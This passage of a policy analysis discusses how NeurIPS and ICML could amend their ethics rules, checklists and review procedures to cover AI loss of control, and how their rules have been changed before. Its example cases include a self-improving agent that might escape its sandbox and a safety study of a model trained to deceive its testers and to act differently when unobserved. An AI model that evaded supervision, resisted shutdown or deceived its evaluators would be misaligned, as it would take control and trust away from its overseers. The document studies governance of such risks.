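- deceiving people strategically.

A compute threshold is easy to check, but it would work badly here. A small team can build a self-modifying agent around someone else's model without training anything, and the optimiser is designed to get the same capability from fewer operations.

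Vishwarupe and colleagues add a trigger based on a paper's text, so that authors can't avoid the rules by denying that their model is dangerous. A paper is in scope if it reports any evaluation of one of the four capabilities, whatever the result. This suits their aim of regulating claims about safety. But if the same trigger were used for questions about loss of control, authors could avoid the questions by not running the tests. It would cover the safety study, which measures deception, but miss the self-improving agent if its developers never tested whether it could replicate.

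Their remedy would be useful more widely. Authors would list each safety claim and the evidence needed to check it. They would publish that evidence by default, show it to a confidential panel if publishing it would be dangerous, or weaken the claim if even the panel couldn't see it. For example, a team that writes "our agent cannot leave its sandbox" would have to let someone examine the sandbox or weaken the claim.

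*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports a trigger based on abilities. Its list of potentially dangerous capabilities includes AI research and development, and autonomy that increases the risk of loss of control. It also warns that current tests can't generally rule out a harmful capability. The question should therefore be limited to what a paper's authors built the system to do or allowed it to do, because they can't know everything it might be capable of.

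The sample question requires a full answer for the self-improving agent. The answer is "no" for the optimiser and drug-discovery papers, and usually for the safety researchers' papers too. The question would still apply to some harmless systems, such as a coding assistant that edits files on a company's server. Its authors could answer in two sentences, which would be useful to anyone who installs it.

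Two papers that include the NeurIPS checklist show what the current questions miss. *MLE Agents* (2026), which is about agents that do machine learning engineering for recommendation systems, answers "No" to the broader impacts question and acknowledges that it doesn't yet discuss risks such as "unsafe model changes" in concrete terms. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which is about training agents to do machine learning research, answers "N/A" to the safeguards question because it doesn't release a high-risk generative model or scraped data. The checklist allows both answers, but the sample question would have required each team to explain who approves an agent's changes and who can undo them.

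### Whether authors would take a new question seriously

Checklists have a poor record on risk. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analysed answers from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, and found that many authors treated the question on risks as optional or answered it superficially, for instance by writing that their work contained no risks. The NeurIPS checklist gets similar answers. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) answers "N/A" under broader impacts and justifies this only by stating that the work has no societal impact.

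*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises NeurIPS in particular for putting broader impacts into a "long and tedious checklist" that doesn't reach a paper's readers. It recommends that audio conferences require an extra page for ethics and show authors good examples from earlier years.

These criticisms apply more to open questions than to factual ones. Authors can easily write that a paper has no societal impact, but they would be more reluctant to write that an agent always obeys a stop command if nobody had tested it. NeurIPS could also let authors answer by pointing to a paragraph in the main text, where readers would find it.

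Another advantage of a checklist answer is that every reviewer sees it. When Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories in full, they found that in most cases only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. They also found that authors often made concessions during the discussion and dropped them after a rejection. They propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, which would need only one more checklist question. Their other proposal, an ethics check before the full paper, would need a new stage of review.

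*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes a different disclosure. Authors would name foreseeable military applications of their work and could attach conditions to its use, such as a ban on using it in autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control". This disclosure would be relevant to drone software that an operator can't call off. It wouldn't help with the self-improving agent, which has no obvious military use and could be dangerous even if users followed every condition.

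### Two changes for ICML

ICML has no checklist like the one at NeurIPS, so an amendment would most likely go in its flagging categories or its general duty. Adding a category would be the smaller change.

> *Illustration:* "Safety and Human Control (e.g., serious accidents, AI systems that evade supervision or shutdown)"

The new category wouldn't give authors any new duties, but it would make a flag against the self-improving agent more likely to reach an ethics reviewer who knows about containing agents. The drug-discovery model could go in either the new category or the old one for inappropriate applications, and this overlap does no harm. Area chairs could still dismiss a flag against the optimiser.

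Safety studies would be harmed most, because a reviewer who sees "evade supervision" on the form and "behaves differently when unobserved" in the abstract will probably tick the box, even if the team contained the model perfectly.

An amendment should not exempt safety research, because research meant to prevent one harm can contribute to another. According to SODA Lab's *Paper Alert* (2026), Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won an Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML 2026 for arguing that researchers who make models safer are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. Ball (2026) calls taking impact statements seriously "a first step" towards dealing with this problem. An amendment could also tell reviewers that a flag isn't an accusation, which would protect safety researchers without exempting their work.

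The other change would narrow the clause under which authors need not address some risks of general-purpose methods "comprehensively". ICML could add a sentence at the end.

An amendment could say, for example, "This exception does not cover risks to human control that the authors observed in their experiments or that follow from what they built the system to do."

The paper on the self-improving agent could then no longer call the agent's escape speculative. The optimiser paper would keep the exception unless its authors had themselves observed a control problem. The safety study and the drug-discovery paper would be unaffected, because their risks were always within the scope of the research.

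It would be tempting to narrow the clause by severity instead.

> *Illustration:* This exception does not cover risks of catastrophic harm, however unlikely.

In practice, this would abolish the exception. With enough steps, anyone can connect a faster optimiser to a catastrophe, and under the words "however unlikely", authors couldn't reply that the connection is too improbable to matter. Thousands of them would have to write about a risk they can't estimate.

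Either version would also need a matching sentence in the call for papers. Otherwise, researchers who build an agent could accept that they have to discuss its risks and still paste in the ready-made impact statement.

### A ban like the one on deadlier weapons

The most severe option would copy the sentence in which NeurIPS refuses research meant to make weapons more lethal.

> *Illustration:* We do not accept research whose primary goal is to enable AI systems to evade or resist human control.

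Hardly anyone has that goal. The self-improving agent prompted the amendment, but its team wants a higher score on programming tasks, so the ban, the harshest of the rules, wouldn't apply even if the agent became impossible to supervise. Nor would it cover the optimiser or the drug-discovery model. Of the four papers, only the safety study is at risk, and it most deserves publication. Its team deliberately trained a model to deceive the people testing it. Their ultimate goal is to detect such behaviour, but a reviewer who looks at what they built could conclude otherwise.

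An exception for research that aims to "detect or prevent" loss of control would protect safety studies, but any team with a dangerous agent could easily claim the exception by adding a section on detection to its paper.

NeurIPS could base the ban on effects instead and refuse research that "makes AI systems harder to control". That would cover the self-improving agent. It might also cover the optimiser, if cheaper training leads to more capable agents, and it would cover studies of how attackers get around a model's safety filters. Reviewers would have to predict effects that specialists disagree about, and a paper would be rejected if they wrongly predicted harm.

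A condition on release would be more practical than a ban on publication. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that releasing a self-modifying agent should require "explicit, logged human authorization", and makes institutional review boards and companies that run laboratories remotely responsible for this. A conference could ask authors to state anonymously during review whether they had this authorisation, and to give the details after acceptance. Of the four papers, only the one on the self-improving agent would need authorisation, if the team published its code.

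| Option | Self-improving agent | Optimiser | Safety study | Drug-discovery model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note on "safety" | Covered | Still open to argument | Covered, with little extra work | Already covered |
| Ninth area in the NeurIPS Code | Authors report on control | Not covered | Covered if the model is an agent | Not covered |
| Checklist question | Needs a full answer | "No" is enough | "No" is usually enough | "No" is enough |
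| ICML category | Easier to flag properly | Flag dismissed, as now | May attract needless flags | Fits two categories |
| ICML clause narrowed by design | Exception no longer applies | Keeps the exception | No change | No change |
| ICML clause narrowed by severity | Exception no longer applies | Wrongly covered | No change | No change |
| Ban based on the primary goal | Wrongly missed | Not covered | At risk of a wrongful ban | Not covered |

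### How many ethics reviewers it would take

The number of ethics reviewers a conference needs is its submissions, times the share sent to ethics review, times the ethics reviews per paper, divided by the papers each ethics reviewer takes. The estimates below use the 21,575 main-track submissions to NeurIPS in 2025 and the 24,661 to ICML in 2026. For both conferences, they assume two ethics reviews per paper, as at ICML, and five papers per ethics reviewer, the limit at NeurIPS.

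Without an amendment, NeurIPS would need 325 ethics reviewers if it flagged papers at its 2023 rate of 3.77 percent. The current rate may be higher. Nishi and colleagues found flags on 2,498 of 47,893 ICLR submissions (5.2 percent) from 2021 to 2026, although they had no public flags for 2021. The number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. At 5.2 percent, NeurIPS would need about 450 ethics reviewers.

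An amendment would add to this, and how much depends on the trigger. The shares in the table are guesses to show the scale, and nobody has measured them.

| Trigger | Assumed share of submissions | Extra papers and reviewers, NeurIPS | Extra papers and reviewers, ICML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that rewrite or copy themselves, or automate AI research | 0.5% | 108 papers, 43 reviewers | 123 papers, 49 reviewers |
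| Any agent that operates a computer | 5% | 1,079 papers, 432 reviewers | 1,233 papers, 493 reviewers |
| Any method that could make AI systems more capable | 40% | 8,630 papers, 3,452 reviewers | 9,864 papers, 3,946 reviewers |

The narrow trigger would be feasible. NeurIPS would need 43 more ethics reviewers, ideally ones who know how to contain an agent, and some of the papers would have been flagged anyway. The broad trigger would need more than ten times the 328 people whom NeurIPS invited to be ethics reviewers in 2022, and there may not be that many people with the right knowledge. Both estimates are low because they assume that each reviewer takes five papers, which is the maximum. If each took three, the narrow trigger would need 72 reviewers and the broad one 5,753.

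The procedure matters most for the middle trigger. If every paper about a computer-using agent went to ethics review, NeurIPS would need more than twice the 325 ethics reviewers it needs at the 2023 rate. With a checklist question, ordinary reviewers would read the answers and flag only the unsatisfactory ones. If they flagged one paper in five, 216 papers would go to ethics review, and NeurIPS would need 86 extra ethics reviewers.

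## Who could adopt an amendment, and how have the rules been changed before?

One year's program chairs could probably add a checklist question at NeurIPS or a flagging category at ICML on their own authority. Changing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics would almost certainly need approval from the board of the foundation that runs the conference, and a search found no published procedure for it. Past changes to the two conferences' rules have taken from four days to more than a year. The fast changes corrected an error or dealt with problems in peer review, which an amendment on loss of control would not do.

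### The NeurIPS board and the yearly chairs

The NeurIPS Foundation is a non-profit corporation with three officers and twelve other board members, according to NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026). A search found no bylaws for the foundation, so outsiders can't tell whether the board has to vote to amend the Code or how large a majority it would need.

The best evidence that the board is in charge comes from 2021. Bengio and colleagues report that the board gave that year's general chair, who heads the organising team, a mandate to form a committee and draft ethics guidelines. Board members also commented on the text. The Code of Ethics followed in 2023. Its committee chairs, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* that "NeurIPS adopted" it, but did not explain who had voted. The committee and the board overlapped,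 though. *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2023* lists Samy Bengio and four people the announcement thanks for contributing: Corinna Cortes, Shakir Mohamed, Alice Oh and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato. Cortes, Oh and Ranzato are still on the board in 2026.

The three committee chairs called the Code "an initial version that will evolve over time" and promised to keep gathering feedback. It is unclear who gathers it now. NeurIPS (2026) lists ethics review chairs among the organisers, but no Code of Ethics committee. The list covers only the people running the 2026 conference, so a committee of the board could still exist.

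The checklist belongs more clearly to the program chairs. The 2021 chairs created it, and Beygelzimer and colleagues hoped that "future Program Chairs will continue to improve and evolve the checklist". The ethics review chairs handle questions from ethics reviewers, so they would be the obvious people to write a note on how to interpret "safety".

### ICML's board and its yearly chairs

ICML's parent body is the International Machine Learning Society, a non-profit incorporated in New Jersey in 2003. Its original bylaws gave all corporate powers to a board of trustees. Each trustee had one vote, and a majority could act by e-mail without a meeting. The society's members elected a third of the trustees every year.

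The society adopted new bylaws in late 2017. In *ICML is changing its constitution*, the researcher John Langford wrote that most of the changes defined roles and committees more clearly. The new version kept the election of board members at large, which he considered the most important part. If he described the revision correctly, members who want a different ethics policy can still vote for board members who support one, though this would be a slow way to amend it.

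The board also includes people who have written the yearly rules. ICML (2022) lists elected members alongside recent program and general chairs, including Csaba Szepesvári, a program chair that year. Three members of the ICML board, Cortes, Hugo Larochelle and Hanna Wallach, were on the NeurIPS board in 2023, and the two boards had the same legal adviser. People with influence at one conference would therefore soon hear about an amendment at the other.

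In practice, ICML's program chairs announce new rules on submission and review. The program chairs, the integrity chair and the ICML Oversight Committee can each investigate suspected misconduct, but that doesn't imply any power to write the rules.

| Text | Who seems to control it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Code of Ethics | The Foundation's board, through a committee | The board's mandate in 2021; overlap with the Code's drafters in 2023 |
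| NeurIPS checklist | Program chairs | The 2021 program chairs created it and left it to their successors |
| NeurIPS handbook | The year's organisers, with some text from the Foundation | NeurIPS's explanation of the 2026 eligibility rule |
| NeurIPS guidance for ethics reviewers | Probably the ethics review chairs | They handle questions from ethics reviewers |
| ICML ethics rules, call for papers and review form | Probably the program chairs | ICML reissues them each year, and the chairs announce new rules |

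### The impact statement lasted one year

In 2018, Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed using peer review to make computer scientists discuss the harm their work could do as well as its benefits. NeurIPS introduced its impact statement two years later and recommended that authors read a post by Hecht. His proposal probably had some influence, but by then others were making similar arguments.

The organisers announced the requirement with the 2020 call for papers, about three months before the 12 May deadline. NeurIPS imposed it on every author, although its communications chair, Michael Littman, told VentureBeat (2020) that the norms for these statements were "not yet well established" and would take shape over several conferences.

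Some researchers objected, including Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. He expected the policy to "lead to trivialization of important issues" and suggested that corporate sponsors should have to publish impact statements too. Joe Redmon, who had given up computer vision research because of its possible dangers, replied to the argument that ethics should be left to specialists. He thought almost no facial recognition research would get published if people took its effects on society seriously. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, called the requirement a step in the right direction. She later helped draft the 2021 guidelines and became one of the three chairs of the Code of Ethics committee.

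At a town hall in 2019, the organisers also suggested that authors might have to state the carbon footprint of their models. The 2020 call didn't include this requirement. Littman told VentureBeat that the concern was "not universally relevant", because many papers are conceptual and need no large-scale computing. The same objection could be made to a requirement about AI agents that escape control. But the 2021 guidelines asked whether a method might cause serious environmental damage, and the Code has an Environment clause.

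In 2021, the new program chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, replaced the separate statement with the checklist. They had read the previous year's author survey, followed a NeurIPS workshop on broader impacts and talked to researchers. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. Dozens of researchers commented on the checklist, and volunteers tested it on their own papers. The chairs also borrowed, sometimes word for word, from ACM's guidance on reporting negative impacts and the ethics questions of NAACL, a language-processing conference, among other sources. A proposal that adapts existing text, such as the sentence in ACM's code about systems with unpredictable risks, would therefore have a precedent.

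The 2021 chairs also gave ethics reviewers only the advisory role they have today. By Littman's account, a year earlier NeurIPS would not accept a flagged paper unless the ethics reviewers assessed it positively. One year's chairs can evidently undo much of what their predecessors set up, including an amendment that exists only in the checklist.

### From the 2021 guidelines to the Code

The 2021 guidelines show that published criticism can change the rules. Bengio and colleagues wrote that they were responding to requests for more structure and transparency. They cited studies by Nanayakkara and colleagues and by Prunkl and colleagues, and a text from the non-profit Partnership on AI. These critics wanted NeurIPS to explain how it judged ethics, which is easier to agree to than adding a disputed risk.

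The drafting committee started from guidelines that NeurIPS gave its ethics reviewers in 2020. Bengio and colleagues describe the committee's members as experts in AI ethics, law and machine learning, and don't mention anyone chosen for knowledge of accidents or of controlling AI systems. Some members may still have known about these subjects, but the guidelines, like that year's flagging areas, came largely from the concerns of 2020.

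NeurIPS broadened its wording on physical harm when it wrote the Code. According to the 2021 announcement, authors should ask whether a method or application could "directly facilitate injury of living beings or raise safety concerns". The Code dropped "directly" and added side effects and potential misuse. (ICML, by contrast, limited its main duty to "directly associated" risks in 2025.) Neither NeurIPS text mentions extreme or long-term risks. The NeurIPS change suggests that drafters can be persuaded to cover more indirect harm as a matter of safety without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

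Bengio, Luccioni and Raji described the Code as the result of "a multi-year effort". Adding one clause might not take as long as writing the whole Code, but the board would have to treat it as a separate task, and there is no public example of how long that takes.

### Rules that chairs changed within weeks

ICML adopted its rules on AI-assisted reviewing much faster. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the program chairs and the integrity chair surveyed the community twice in November 2025. On 10 December, at most six weeks after the first survey, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025) announced two policies. One prohibited reviewers from using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the other permitted some uses. Reviewers didn't receive papers to review until February.

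Some researchers thought LLMs could improve peer review, while others saw them as a grave danger to academia. The chairs wrote a rule that accommodated both views rather than wait for agreement. Researchers are divided over loss of control too, so disagreement alone isn't a good reason to do nothing. However, the chairs had little choice but to set a policy on LLMs, because reviewers were going to use them with or without one.

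The same chairs also acted against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of submissions that differ only slightly. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) says such papers burden the peer-review system. Both rules solved problems the chairs faced in running the conference. A dangerous agent doesn't make the conference harder to run, and an amendment about it would add to the chairs' work.

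NeurIPS set a more encouraging precedent in May 2026, when its newsletter announced that every dataset submitted to the Evaluations and Datasets track must come with "Responsible AI" metadata, a machine-readable description meant to improve transparency and responsible use. This requirement has no obvious benefit for the people running peer review. It also applies to only one track, which limits the damage if it works badly. Chairs who hesitate to ask every NeurIPS author about agents could first try the question in that track, on papers that present tests for agents.

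### The sanctions rule of March 2026

The fastest change to a NeurIPS text concerned who may submit papers. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that a handbook NeurIPS released on 23 March 2026 explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions for the first time. NeurIPS considers peer review, editing and publishing to be services, and US law prohibits it from providing services to "Specially Designated Nationals", the people and organisations on the main US sanctions list. But the handbook linked to a search tool that covered a much wider set of restrictions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) reported that the rule shut out companies such as Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC.

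According to Global Times, the China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by telling Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or work for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation announced the same measures on 26 March, and the China Society of Image and Graphics protested that day. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS.

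NeurIPS apologised on 27 March, four days after releasing the handbook. It blamed a miscommunication between the Foundation and its legal team, replaced the link and clarified the text. The organising committee said it was "particularly saddened to learn of this institutional miscommunication". This suggests that the Foundation had put the rule into the handbook and that the yearly organisers hadn't fully understood it.

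NeurIPS kept the core of the rule. According to its corrected page, *Institutional Eligibility*, it still refuses papers from anyone on the main sanctions list and from anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" them, the same words Global Times had quoted from the original handbook. The page adds that NeurIPS will consider institutions with "Non-SDN" status, which are outside the main list. It also places the sanctions office in the State Department. The office is part of the Treasury, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) notes, so NeurIPS may have written the correction in a hurry.

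The episode shows that NeurIPS can change its handbook in the middle of a submission season, but it is a poor model for an ethics amendment. The objectors controlled funding and recognition for a large group of authors, and people worried about loss of control have no comparable leverage. NeurIPS was also able to correct a mistake without giving up any principle. Leaving loss of control out of the Code may have been an oversight or a choice, but either way the next conference can go ahead without anyone at NeurIPS admitting an error.

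### The shortest route at ICML

ICML can change its rules more quickly than NeurIPS. Huang and colleagues have released the 2027 call for papers, which sets a submission deadline of 22 January, so any new duty for authors would have to be announced very soon to give them fair notice. Only reviewers use the flagging categories, so those could change later. If the 2027 timetable resembles the last one, reviewers will start work in February, and the chairs could add a category for safety and human control as late as January.

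The people to ask for an amendment are the five program chairs: Furong Huang, Julien Mairal, Courtney Paquette, Weijie Su and Andrew Gordon Wilson. Su was integrity chair for 2026 and helped write the LLM policy, so he has recent experience introducing a disputed rule at short notice. The chairs could survey authors and reviewers first, as their predecessors did, and ask about a specific proposed sentence instead of AI risk in general.

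Narrowing the clause on general-purpose methods would be harder in time, since authors are already preparing papers under the existing wording. It would fit better in the rules for 2028. New chairs can drop a rule that earlier chairs adopted, but ICML's chairs often keep what they inherit. For example, the 2026 chairs kept the 2025 wording of the main duty. This habit helps keep the current exception in place, and it would also help an amendment last.

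### The shortest route at NeurIPS

Any change at NeurIPS would apply to the 2027 conference at the earliest, because this year's authors have already submitted and ethics review ended in August. Adding a checklist question would be the quickest way to amend the rules. If the 2027 organisers keep to this year's calendar, they will publish their handbook in March, so a proposal should reach the program chairs during the winter to leave them time to test the question on volunteers' papers, as the 2021 chairs did. The ethics review chairs could add a note for ethics reviewers later, before reviews begin in July.

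The December conference in Sydney is a good place to raise the subject, though it comes too late for this year's papers. The 2019 organisers used a town hall to suggest the carbon-footprint requirement, and a similar meeting would let a proposer hear objections before the chairs write anything. Vishwarupe and colleagues' published proposal on safety claims wouldn't amend the Code, but the 2021 drafters' citations suggest that a paper of this kind can have influence.

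An amendment to the Code itself should go to the board at the same time. Hsuan-Tien Lin and Razvan Pascanu, the general chairs for 2026, are also board members, and so are the three remaining contributors to the Code. A proposer could ask the board to give a small committee a mandate, as it did in 2021, this time with at least one member who knows how to contain an AI agent.

It would be a bad idea for the yearly organisers to try to bypass the board by editing the copy of the Code in their handbook. Authors would then have two versions that differed in substance, and anyone who disliked the new clause could argue that only the standing page counts.

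### Where a proposal could fail

Program chairs' first objection will probably be the extra work. The 2021 chairs wanted to place "minimal burden on authors", and both conferences now receive more than twice as many submissions as NeurIPS did then. The best way to address this objection is to ask a question that most authors can answer with "no". This would also address Littman's point about relevance, while a duty on every author would address neither.

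Grosse's objection is harder to answer, because the short impact statements of 2020 partly confirmed it. Asking for the results of a shutdown test instead of an opinion would address at least part of it.

The board might refuse because the Code is supposed to reflect "the norms and values of the NeurIPS community", and that community disagrees about these risks. Surveys suggest that many researchers take them seriously, but a board member could fairly reply that researchers can worry about a risk without wanting a rule about it. None of the surveys cited here included a question about whether researchers wanted a clause on human control in the Code.

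Board members' employers may also influence the decision. Eight of the fifteen people on the NeurIPS board list a company as their affiliation, four of them Google. Companies that build agents would have to answer the new questions whenever their employees submitted papers, and might not want to describe their safeguards in public. These affiliations don't show how any board member would vote, and some may prefer a clear rule to letting reviewers improvise. Wording that lets authors describe an agent's limits without revealing how to get around them would remove the more reasonable part of the companies' objection.

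After the sanctions affair, the Foundation may also want its lawyers to review any new clause closely. The lawyers could worry that a statement such as "people can stop this agent" makes the conference appear to guarantee that the agent is safe. NeurIPS could state that it publishes the authors' answers without certifying them.

A proposal could also fail without anyone rejecting it. Because NeurIPS has no clear public procedure for amendments, the program chairs can refer a proposal to the board, and the board can leave it to the program chairs. Sending the checklist question to the chairs and the Code clause to the board, and telling each about the other request, would make it harder for them to do this.
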